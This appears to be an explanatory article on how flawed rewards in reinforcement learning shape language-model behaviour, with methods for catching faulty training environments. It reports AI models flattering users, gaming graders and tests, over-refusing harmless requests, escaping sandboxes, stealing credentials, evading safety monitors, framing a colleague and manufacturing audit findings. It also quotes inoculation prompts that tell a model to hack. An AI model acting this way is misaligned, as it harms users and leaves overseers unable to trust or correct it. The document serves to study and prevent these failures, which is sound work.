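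Expert testers came closest to noticing the flattery. Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were more worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI released the update anyway because the user trial had gone well, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI's account is an early assessment, and the company didn't publish training runs with each change removed, so it isn't known how much of the flattery came from the feedback reward.

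A controlled experiment shows that rewards from users can change a model's behaviour outside the rewarded task, and that the change can be confined to some users. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 small models with GRPO on simulated user satisfaction. Half the simulated users wanted approval for a bad idea, and the other half were open to good advice. After training, one model said "Go for it!" to an aspiring fashion model who was considering smoking to stay thin, but suggested healthier ways to manage stress to a cautious new parent. A test that averaged over all users could easily understate such a problem.

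Whether larger models were safer depended on the role they played. As a life coach, larger models were less likely to exploit the users who wanted approval (a correlation of −0.84 between size and the largest gap in harmful behaviour between the two groups of users). As a general assistant giving advice, they were more likely to do so (+0.81). Most existing safety benchmarks didn't predict which models would behave harmfully, although a benchmark for flattery was a good predictor in the advice task. The models had at most 14 billion parameters and another model played the users, so these results are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does in a product like ChatGPT.

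### How the goblins spread

A year later OpenAI traced a sillier habit, mentioning goblins, to a much narrower reward. After it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company checked its responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included in the check. The word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses since the launch, and "gremlin" 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

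Mentions of the creatures rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time they were linked to one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT. This personality, "Nerdy", told the model to be playful with language. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Mentions of goblins were therefore about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it.

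OpenAI compared training responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins with responses to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the responses that mentioned the creatures. That reward was meant to encourage playfulness, and mentioning such creatures is an easy way to sound playful.

This explained the goblins in Nerdy's responses, but a third of all mentions came from other responses. OpenAI tracked the words through training with and without the Nerdy instructions and found that their use rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, even though the reward applied only with the instructions. For example, if mentions tripled from 1 in 100 responses to 3 in 100 with the instructions, they would also roughly triple without them, from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000.

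Reused text then gave the habit a second way to spread. Some of the responses that earned high rewards contained creature words, and OpenAI used model-written responses as examples for later models to imitate. A search of the examples for GPT-5.5 found many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction for Codex, its coding agent, to suppress these mentions.

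There is direct evidence that the reward favoured creature words, but the evidence that Nerdy training spread them to other responses is weaker, because some other reward could have made them more common in both Nerdy and other responses. A training run without the Nerdy reward would show which explanation is right. Still, the rise in GPT-5.5 is hard to explain without some kind of transfer, since the Nerdy personality was already gone.

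Similar fixations appear in smaller experiments. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a model learned to write stories that a reward model scored highly, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The paper's remedy is to add penalties for such patterns as they appear. This worked on a pattern only once a penalty explicitly covered it, so a general instruction to vary the writing may not be enough. A grader that reads one response at a time is unlikely to penalise these patterns, because a single goblin or galactic empire does no harm.

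### From cheating on tests to wider misconduct

A model that learns to cheat on its training tasks might also learn something worse. This concern comes partly from research on imitation training. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave dangerous medical advice and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

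In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported the same kind of spread from reinforcement learning. They first taught a model some ways to cheat, either in its prompt or by training it on synthetic documents. They then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's real training runs in which those cheats worked. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov summarise the outcome as strong and consistent misalignment. The model cooperated with malicious people, sabotaged work and pretended to share its developers' aims.

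Such a result has at least two explanations. One is that the model learns something about its own character. If it repeatedly does what it has learned to regard as bad, training may make it act like a bad model everywhere. The other is what OpenAI calls reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and acts accordingly. A reward-seeking model should misbehave mainly where it can gain a score, so testing with a conversation about ethics might expose the first kind of model but not the second.

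### Anthropic's experiment with 80 hackable environments

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that fits the second explanation better. It trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 real training environments with known faults. Models had already hacked some of these environments during real training runs, and quality reviews had found that a model could hack the others. Anthropic regards the result as a plausible picture of a training run without its usual work to prevent and detect reward hacking.

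The trained model was willing to cause serious harm for a higher score. In simulated security exercises, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key, sometimes after describing those systems as real. Another language model simulated the results of all its actions in these exercises, so nothing real was at risk. The trained model also tampered with its own reward, gave dangerous biological advice to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to evade safety monitoring so that it could cheat. Its chain of thought showed a strong drive to satisfy the grader.

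The clearest figures come from a later test, which Anthropic reported in its September 2026 assessment of security incidents involving its models. The model could complete the task only by taking a prohibited action, attacking a simulated version of Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and datasets. The prompt said that exploiting an unrelated weakness didn't count. The exploits were deliberately simple, so the test measured willingness to attack more than skill.

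| Model | Runs with an attack |
|---|---|
| Eight production models, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.1 | 0% |
| Opus variant trained on hackable environments | 38% |

With so few runs, the true rate for the variant could be from about 26% to 52%. Before training on hackable environments, the model never carried out an unauthorised attack in Anthropic's original simulations. This comparison is the best evidence that the training caused the change, because the two versions otherwise share the same history.

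The model seemed well behaved when there was no clear grader or when misconduct wouldn't have raised its score. Anthropic found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or pursued rewards beyond its current task. The researchers found it very hard to tell from ordinary alignment tests that anything was wrong, so a developer relying on those tests could have released the model.

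It is less certain how far this explains the behaviour of released models. A normal training run contains far fewer hackable environments, and the experiment doesn't show how many are enough to cause the change. Released models do show milder signs. Anthropic noted that Opus 4.8 itself tended to reason about how its work would be graded, though this apparently had modest effects on its behaviour. OpenAI has seen training versions of several frontier models reason explicitly about what a grader would reward.

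Anthropic's incidents are also hard to explain by bad rewards alone. In one, a security exercise was accidentally connected to the internet, and Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while insisting that they were simulated. The assessment calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. Anthropic searched its training records and found milder cases, most often ones where the model decided to break a rule because the tests wouldn't check it. A classifier flagged biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's responses early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late in it. If the rewards had been teaching this habit directly, the rate should have risen. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason some of its models cross boundaries more than others, but has not confirmed this.

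### Mixed results with open models

Outside researchers can't inspect Anthropic's models or environments, so the UK AI Security Institute repeated the November 2025 study with open ones. Its paper, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026), describes training Olmo and GPT-OSS models of 7 to 120 billion parameters on competitive programming problems with three built-in loopholes. Some models learned about the loopholes from the prompt, which also included an instruction not to use them, and others from roughly 70,000 synthetic documents.

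The models usually learned to hack, but wider misconduct was inconsistent. The table shows the most misaligned of the runs that used the prompt, and all the runs that learned to hack from documents. The last column covers a scenario in which the model works for a trading firm and can gain influence by fabricating evidence against a colleague.

| Model | Source of knowledge | Average misalignment | Framed a colleague |
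|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | prompt | 4.0–4.3% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | prompt | 6.4% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | prompt | 4.1% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B | documents | 10.0–12.8% | 39–65% |
| Olmo 32B | documents | 5.7–6.3% | 15–25% |

Much of the misconduct occurred in one scenario, and the model showed little of it when answering general questions about its values. Some of it had other causes. Training on the documents alone made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model became slightly more misaligned even when the loopholes were closed. GPT-OSS 120B became less misaligned in one set of runs.

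Golechha and colleagues also scored misalignment more strictly than Anthropic's study did. They found that the original judges sometimes counted gibberish, confusion or philosophical discussion as misalignment when scoring small open models, so they replaced those judges with one that looked for clear ill intent. The remaining cases are more convincing as a result, but the rates are hard to compare with Anthropic's.

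Yudelson and Ivanov found even less misalignment. They trained GPT-OSS 120B and the much larger Kimi K2.5 on a wide range of hackable coding environments, without telling the models about any of the hacks. Both learned to hack reliably, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" first. The habit also carried over to some new tasks, including a test in which a model can cheat at chess. Yet misalignment scores were close to zero on all but one of the six tests from the November 2025 study, and Kimi sometimes failed that one before training as well.

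Partway through training, the researchers even tried to provoke misalignment by adding a prompt that called hacking terrible and evil. Hacking fell for a while and then recovered, but no wider misconduct appeared. The models never mentioned the prompt in the responses the researchers read.

Yudelson and Ivanov attribute this to the models learning a set of tricks instead of a general drive to maximise reward. In unfamiliar environments, the models often stopped after the first exploit they tried, even when a little searching would have found a better one. Yudelson and Ivanov add that their training may have been too weak, and that nearly all their environments involved software.

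In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and described the available hacks in the prompt. Misalignment rose as the model learned to hack, with no such rise in runs where it never learned to.

| Study | Models | Environments | Prior knowledge of hacks | Wider misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Claude | real training environments for code | prompt or documents | strong and consistent |
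| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | programming contests, three hacks | prompt or documents | inconsistent |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.5 | many kinds of coding task | none | almost none |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | 103 impossible problems | prompt | clear |

The most obvious difference is whether the model was given a description of the hacks beforehand. A description may teach the model to treat them as one kind of bad behaviour, so that learning to hack also changes how it behaves outside coding. Without one, the model may learn each hack as just another technique. However, GPT-OSS 120B showed little wider misconduct in the UK study even when its prompt described the hacks. Training one model on the same environments with and without the description would test this explanation.

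The choice of model probably matters too. Yudelson and Ivanov showed that both of their models become broadly misaligned after imitation training on bad examples. But reinforcement learning may affect a model's character differently, because it builds on what the model already writes rather than on outside examples. There may also be more negative results that were never published. A commenter on their post says that several private attempts to produce wider misconduct through reinforcement learning failed.

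Yudelson and Ivanov's results disagree less with Anthropic's 2026 experiment than they appear to. Anthropic's model also seemed aligned when no score was at stake, and many of the tests that Yudelson and Ivanov used have no obvious score. Both groups found models that cheat for reward and otherwise behave much as before. The large difference is that Anthropic's model persisted through long attacks, while the open models often stopped when their first trick failed. Anthropic's model may have persisted partly because it was more capable. If so, weak models are a poor guide to how the same faulty rewards would affect stronger ones.

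### Changing what the prompt says about cheating

If misconduct spreads because the model learns that it is breaking the rules, a developer can use inoculation prompting, which means stating in the training prompt that reward hacking is acceptable. A response that hacks then no longer breaks the rules. The developer removes the statement when deploying the model. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reproduces typical wordings. One asks the model to hack whenever it can, to help the developers understand their environments. A milder one gives only the goal of making the grading script pass.

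Inoculation prompting was one of three measures that worked in the November 2025 study. The others were preventing the hacking and giving the model varied safety training. Jose and Stastny confirmed the effect of the prompts on Llama. Inoculated models still learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that never learned to hack.

The idea that reward hacking is a useful way to find faults has to be in the prompt during training, at least at the scale Jose and Stastny tested. They also tried to teach it in advance, with about 56,000 synthetic documents. The model spoke well of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning, but it then became more misaligned, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. A model's stated opinion of a behaviour is therefore a poor predictor of how learning that behaviour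 will affect it.

Inoculation has not shown a clear benefit elsewhere. Golechha and colleagues tried six prompts on a 7-billion-parameter model. The model learned to hack under all of them, soonest when the prompt invited it to, and it scored worst on two of the misalignment tests after inoculation. These results could be due to chance, because each prompt was run only once and the rates were low.

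Dubiński and colleagues raise the more serious objection that the misconduct may only be hidden. They trained GPT-4o by imitation on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned. But when they asked it to format its answers like code, the rate was 25.0%, and with only 20% insecure code it was still 22.3%. A further 10,000 examples of good behaviour did not remove the problem.

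Inoculation left the same kind of trigger. The inoculating prompt could bring the misconduct back, as could harmless prompts of a similar form, even ones with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker when the model learned from its own responses or when the examples included reasoning. Both conditions are closer to reinforcement learning, but none of these experiments used it. The question is somewhat urgent in practice because, according to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used inoculation in production training. Any test of an inoculated model should include prompts that resemble its training tasks.

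### Adding alignment training

Anthropic's other approach is to reward good conduct in situations that encourage cheating. The developer makes an ordinary task impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, such as requiring a permission the model doesn't have. The model earns the reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get round the obstacle. Because the developer added the obstacle, it knows which tasks are impossible and when to reward the model for stopping.

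Anthropic had a few such environments ready when it trained Mythos 5, but there were weak signs that they made the model lazy. It trained one version with them and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, though the difference was within the usual variation between runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now considers removing the environments a mistake.

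A later experiment took a copy of Mythos 5 saved midway through reinforcement learning and continued training it with a larger set of alignment environments. A grader scored the severity of biased reasoning in simulated scenarios from 1 (best) to 10.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Midway through training | 5.2 |
| Continued with more alignment environments | 2.8 |
| Mythos 5 as released | 4.1 |

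The score fell in both cases, but more than twice as far with the added environments. The released version's training also added a penalty for asking the user unnecessary questions, so the environments may not account for the whole gap. Anthropic also found that alignment training substantially reduced reward hacking and reward-seeking in its August experiment.

Teaching a model good values in general protects it much less if other rewards still encourage breaking them. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained GPT-OSS 20B to follow a written constitution that required it to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. They then trained it with rewards for doing the opposite. In one experiment, they rewarded the model for answering harmful requests that had been rewritten as mathematics problems.

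| Share of rewritten requests with a harmful answer | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No constitution training | 82% | about the same as the next row |
| Constitution training first | 60% | about the same as the row above |
| Constitution training first, and still rewarded on other prompts | lower than without it | 65% |

Before this training, the original model answered 8% of such requests harmfully. Constitution training only slowed the change, and a constitution without the rule against harm slowed it about as much. The training also affected how the models justified harmful answers. By the end, 92% of the constitution-trained models' harmful answers followed reasoning that the rules didn't apply, such as the claim that a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The figure for the original model was 34%.

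The results for cheating on code were similar. Training in hackable environments raised the original model's cheating rate on one set of impossible problems from 3% to 38%. The constitution-trained models also learned to cheat, even with the constitution reward mixed in, and monitors caught a smaller share of their cheats. But these models still cheated less on written tasks unlike the ones in training, and learning to answer harmful requests barely increased their lying.

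Pairing a narrow reward with prompts where the same behaviour is penalised may limit how far that behaviour spreads. In the same experiment, the harmful answers barely spread to requests in their original wording, because the training included those requests and penalised harmful answers to them. Harmful answers did become somewhat more common for requests rewritten as code, which the training hadn't covered. OpenAI described no similar penalty for goblins outside the Nerdy personality.

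Khursheed and colleagues used a small model and a modest amount of constitution training, so a large developer might achieve more. But their constitution reward applied to other prompts, while the faulty environments kept rewarding cheating. Anthropic's alignment environments rewarded restraint on tasks where cheating is tempting, which may be why they worked better. Even so, a developer who knows that an environment rewards cheating should repair or remove it before trying to offset its effects.

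## Checking the rewards before, during and after training

A faulty environment is easiest to fix before the model has trained on it. Afterwards, the developer has to work out what the model learned from the fault, return to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and repeat the training. But some faults appear only once the model starts optimising for a reward, so developers also need to check during and after training.

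In a hypothetical case, a team trains a coding assistant on three rewards, each from 0 to 1, for passing tests, being brief and complying with the company's policy. The training system adds them with equal weights.

### Before training

The team can start by trying to earn the rewards without doing the task. It writes a few responses that no user would want and runs them through the real scoring code alongside some good ones.

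| Response to a harmless request | Tests | Brevity | Policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short program | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Correct, long program | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Program that prints a constant | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "Sorry, I can't help with that" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Nothing at all | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In an afternoon, without training anything, the team has learned that the three useless responses each earn as much as a correct but long program. If it now rewards brevity only when the tests pass, and gives no policy reward for an empty response or a needless refusal, those two responses earn 0, the constant earns 1 and the long program still earns 2. The team should save the whole list and score it again whenever anyone changes the scoring code. It can also tell a capable model to get the highest score it can in a sealed copy of the environment, which may reveal exploits the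 team missed.

The next step is to confirm that honest work can earn the reward, usually by running a reference solution. Anthropic gave another reason for this check in August 2026, when it asked outside testers to confirm that every security challenge is solvable. If a target is offline or a task can't be completed, agents often look for another way to finish, and are then more likely to go beyond what the exercise allows.

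Under the same guidance, testers should phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). In the incidents behind this advice, the prompt wrongly stated that Claude had no internet access. Anthropic thinks this may have led the model to doubt that the systems it found were real. False claims in training prompts could teach a model a similar doubt.

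Then the team should read a random sample of the actual input to each scorer. Redwood Research recommended this for reward code after the accidental scoring of reasoning, and it works for any scorer. If a fault affects a fraction f of responses, reading about 3/f of them gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A fault in 1% of responses therefore requires reading about 300, and much rarer faults need an automatic test.

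Reviewers should read the sample alongside the prompt. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a review before training for reward hacks and mismatches between prompt and reward. For example, a prompt might ask for a detailed explanation while a length penalty lowers the score for giving one. A separate review checked whether any environment rewarded goals that reach far beyond the task, or made power and resources useful for earning reward. It found none that scored highly on either.

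The main review found and fixed many problems but missed others, and the company had not measured how effective the review was. A team can measure its own review by planting faults. If it mixes 50 environments with known faults in with the usual ones and the reviewers find 40, they probably miss about a fifth of faults like those. The team can infer little from this about kinds of fault it didn't plant.

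Finally, the team should do a brief run on each reward alone and read the responses before it combines the rewards.

### Estimating which behaviours will spread

A bad response that scores well is a danger only if the model learns to write it, and most arguments about what a model will learn are still qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition to make these arguments quantitative. The framework measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common in the model. Apollo aims to identify the pressures that spread misaligned traits so that developers can remove them. The team tested the framework in different reinforcement learning pipelines. The paper appeared on 3 December 2026, so other groups have had no time to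 check it.

The developers of the Beam model use a formula of their own for a related purpose, prediction. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, which borrows the idea from population genetics, a behaviour's growth in one batch under GRPO is

growth = c × π × Ā

where π is the share of responses that show the behaviour, Ā is their average advantage, and c is a constant for the training set-up. Growth here is on a logarithmic scale, so 0.1 multiplies the behaviour's weight by about 1.11.

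Suppose the invented team's starting model refuses 4% of harmless requests, with an average advantage of +1.2, and writes clear comments in 50% of its programs, with an average advantage of +0.1. Multiplying frequency by advantage gives 0.048 for the refusals and 0.050 for the comments, so training reinforces the two about equally, even though refusals are much rarer. As refusals become more frequent, π rises and the reinforcement grows. It weakens again only when refusals fill most of each group and few lower-scoring responses remain.

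If the training system normalises each reward separately and adds the results, the team can also see how much each reward contributes. The +1.2 for refusals might be the sum of −0.9 from tests, +0.8 from policy and +1.3 from brevity. Brevity contributes more than policy in this case, although a team that saw refusals rising would probably blame the policy reward.

Beam's developers compared predicted and actual gains across 318 training runs. The model's behaviour before reinforcement learning was already informative, but a behaviour's frequency could change dramatically during training. Predictions were more accurate when they used both the starting frequency and the advantage.

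A behaviour can have a high average advantage even if the reward doesn't favour it directly. For example, programs with comments may score well because they tend to be more carefully written. OpenAI's comparison of responses with and without creature words left a similar question open. To test whether the comments themselves raise the score, the team can delete them from a few hundred programs, change nothing else and score the programs again. The formula also can't predict the spread of a behaviour that never appears in the sample. If the model does something once in 10,000 responses, a sample of 1,000 will miss it about nine times out of ten.

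### During training

The invented team logs each reward separately and keeps two measures that earn no reward. One runs the model's programs on a second set of tests, hidden from the model and from the reward. The other is over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model declines. Here is the invented log:

| Step | Tests | Brevity | Policy | Total reward | Hidden tests | Over-refusal |
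|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.38 | 4% |
| 200 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 2.10 | 0.40 | 9% |
| 400 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 2.28 | 0.22 | 21% |

Someone watching only the total reward would let this run continue. The total rises by 0.90 in the first 200 steps, but only 0.05 of that comes from tests. In the next 200 steps it rises by another 0.18, made up of +0.19 from brevity, +0.13 from policy and −0.14 from tests. The model is now producing shorter, more compliant responses at the expense of correct programs.

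Some programs pass the visible tests but fail the hidden ones, which the test reward doesn't detect. At the start, they make up at least 5% of the programs that pass the visible tests (0.40 − 0.38, divided by 0.40). By step 200 the figure is at least 11%, and by step 400 at least 29%. The model may be fitting its programs to the visible tests. The team can check this by reading some of the programs that pass the visible tests but fail the hidden ones.

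The nearly perfect policy score is also suspicious, because a refusal earns both the brevity and policy rewards, and the model now refuses 21% of harmless requests. Refusals explain only part of the fall in the hidden-test score from 0.40 at step 200 to 0.22. At step 200 the model answered 91% of harmless requests. If it refused coding requests at the same rate, 0.40 / 0.91 = 44% of its answers to them passed the hidden tests. Had its programs stayed as good, refusing 21% would have lowered the score to about 0.35, so most of the fall comes from worse programs.

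Before the run begins, the team should write down the conditions for stopping it, because a rising total reward makes it tempting to wait. Suppose it decides to stop if the hidden-test score falls more than five points below its best value, or if over-refusal goes above 10%. Both conditions are met at step 400 in the log. If over-refusal rose steadily between the two checkpoints, it passed 10% at around step 217, so a team that measured every 50 steps would have stopped at step 250 and saved 150 steps of training.

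The checkpoint to restore is step 200, which has the best hidden-test score and is still within the limit on refusals. With 500 problems, its two-point gain on hidden tests could be due to chance, but the rise in refusals from 4% to 9% is too large to be. A team that can't accept 9% has to go back to an earlier checkpoint, which is a good reason to save one every 50 steps. Whichever checkpoint it restores, the team has to change the rewards before continuing, because the same three rewards added in the same way would push the model in the same direction again.

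Numbers alone rarely explain a change, so someone should read responses at every checkpoint. A random sample shows what the model usually does. The highest-scoring responses show what training is about to make more common, and responses that score well but fail an unrewarded measure are where exploits are most likely to be. Verma suggests what to check first when a log looks wrong:

| What the log shows | What to check first |
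|---|---|
| The reward stays at zero | Whether scores vary within a group, and whether the script extracts answers correctly |
| The reward rises but held-out results fall | Each part of the reward, and samples of behaviour |
| The reward is above zero but no more tasks get solved | Whether the model can reach a solution at all |
| An earlier result won't reproduce | The number of test questions, the sampling settings and the answer extraction |

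### Anthropic's rollback and freeze

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training prompts mentioned a reviewer, but the notes also appeared on tasks that didn't mention one. The model also kept using disclaimers to game its honesty reward.

Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, changed the environments that had produced them and resumed training. This lost three days, which is modest for a run of that size, and was possible only because somebody noticed early and a clean checkpoint existed. A year earlier, Anthropic did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to reward hack until late in training.

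After Sonnet 3.7, the company expanded its monitoring from a handful of classifiers to an automated review of every environment before and during training. By spring 2026, teams were producing environments faster than the system could vet them, and a person had to rule on each one it flagged. Tracing the accidental training on chains of thought had also exposed other problems in code that had grown messy over time.

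In April the company froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. The quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the underlying software, and rewards and environments must now follow an agreed specification. During the freeze, the people who had built the environments tested and repaired them. Every repaired environment needed a new certificate before it could enter another training run.

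During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for faults that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It reinstated them only after they were repaired. Since these environments were already in production, the earlier checks had either passed them or never covered them.

Even then, human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false positives, so faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have. This mistake is easy to make when false alarms are common. Suppose 100 of 1,000 environments are faulty, and a monitor flags 90 of those along with 10% of the sound ones. The reviewers then see 180 warnings, half of them wrong. If they also dismiss one in ten of the correct warnings, nine flagged faulty environments stay in training, along with the ten the monitor missed. Anthropic is tightening the criteria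 for dismissing a warning and wants the environments' builders to help make the warnings more precise. A team could also require a second reviewer for each dismissal, and include warnings about a few known faults to see whether reviewers dismiss them.

Anthropic suspects that this work prevented more serious misconduct in its released models, and that the remaining faults contributed to the security incidents it disclosed that summer. Its experiment of deliberately training a model on 80 hackable environments supports the general idea that bad environments do harm. The experiment can't show how much harm the freeze prevented, because nobody trained a model on the April environments as they were.

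### After training

The finished model needs a separate test for each aim, overlapping as little as possible with the reward used in training. For code, that means new problems with tests written by people who did not write the training tests. For compliance, policy experts should judge a sample of responses, including some to harmless requests, and any automatic grader should come from a different model family than the grader used in training. For brevity, readers should judge whether the responses leave anything out, since a word count would only repeat the reward.

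The tests also have to be large enough. Verma ranked search agents on 36 questions, and the ranking changed when he used 500. For a model that answers 27% correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 15 percentage points with 36 questions and 4 with 500. Most published differences between reward formulas are smaller than 15 points.

To measure what each reward contributed, the team removes one at a time and trains again from the same starting model. With three rewards, this takes five runs, including one with all three, three that each leave one out, and a baseline trained on the test reward alone. If scores on hidden tests recover without the brevity reward, that reward caused most of the drop.

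Removing one reward at a time can miss the cause of a problem when two rewards each produce it. In the invented case, the brevity and policy rewards both favour refusals, so if either is removed, the other may still produce them. The removed reward would then seem not to be responsible. The run trained on the test reward alone would have few refusals, showing that the other two rewards were jointly responsible.

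Chance can also make otherwise identical runs end differently. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained a model with a reward it could cheat, using three random seeds, and two of the three runs collapsed. A team that can't repeat every run should at least repeat the two it is choosing between.

### What detectors miss

A detector that flags cheating is useful for finding faults, and it can also be used in training to subtract points from every response it flags. Ward and colleagues tested what happens when such a detector misses some kinds of cheating. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on an arithmetic game in which it could cheat in several ways, and penalised it only for the one kind of cheating that the detector could recognise.

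The model stopped using the kind of cheating that the detector caught, but it learned another kind, which appeared in about 26% of its responses. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. The detector would have logged no cheating, and the researchers found the second kind only because they had a held-out check of the answers. Developers often lack such a check on the tasks where a detector matters most.

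Their alternative keeps the detector out of the reward. They add two sets of new parameters to the model. Responses that the detector flags update only the first set, and other responses update both. After training, they delete the first set. The model also trains on a separate task where it can't cheat, with only the second set switched on, so that it still works after the deletion.

Cheating of every kind fell to nearly zero. On a version of the game that allowed no cheating, the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. When the same set-up did not send flagged responses to their own parameters, the model still cheated on roughly 22% of responses, so the detector's flags helped reduce cheating. The evidence from reinforcement learning covers small models and simple tasks, and it is not yet known whether cheating separates so cleanly in a large coding agent.

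After its summer incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and built a classifier to catch models that probe or escape their environments. It adapted the version used in training to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade the classifier.

Detectors can also report problems that aren't there. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small Claude model, Haiku 4.5, to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, and then for correctly identifying a behaviour they had planted. The auditor gamed both rewards by manufacturing alarming findings or announcing conclusions it had not established.

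A reward based on comparing two investigations of the same model worked better. The researchers also had to include models with nothing planted in them to keep false alarms low. The final auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Opus 4.6, and rarely flagged a clean model. Anyone who uses an automatic auditor to judge a training run should test it on models known to be sound as well as on models with known faults.

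Held-out tests have a different weakness. They catch only the problems that someone thought to test for. The invented team measured over-refusal because it is a familiar failure, but few teams would have tested for notes to an imaginary reviewer. A held-out test also becomes less independent each time a developer changes the rewards in response to its results and trains again, because the developer is then selecting for models that pass. It helps to keep one set of tests unused until the final decision.

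Rosu and Wang used a method that can reveal changes nobody specified in advance. A small language model summarised the auditor's strategy in each of 81,000 transcripts. Software then grouped similar summaries, and a model named each group by how it differed from the others. The auditors that had gamed their rewards stood out immediately. One had become aggressive and manipulative, and another pressed its targets to confess. A developer could apply this method to responses from successive checkpoints and read the groups that grow fastest. It would miss anything the summaries leave out, so people must still read some of the original responses.
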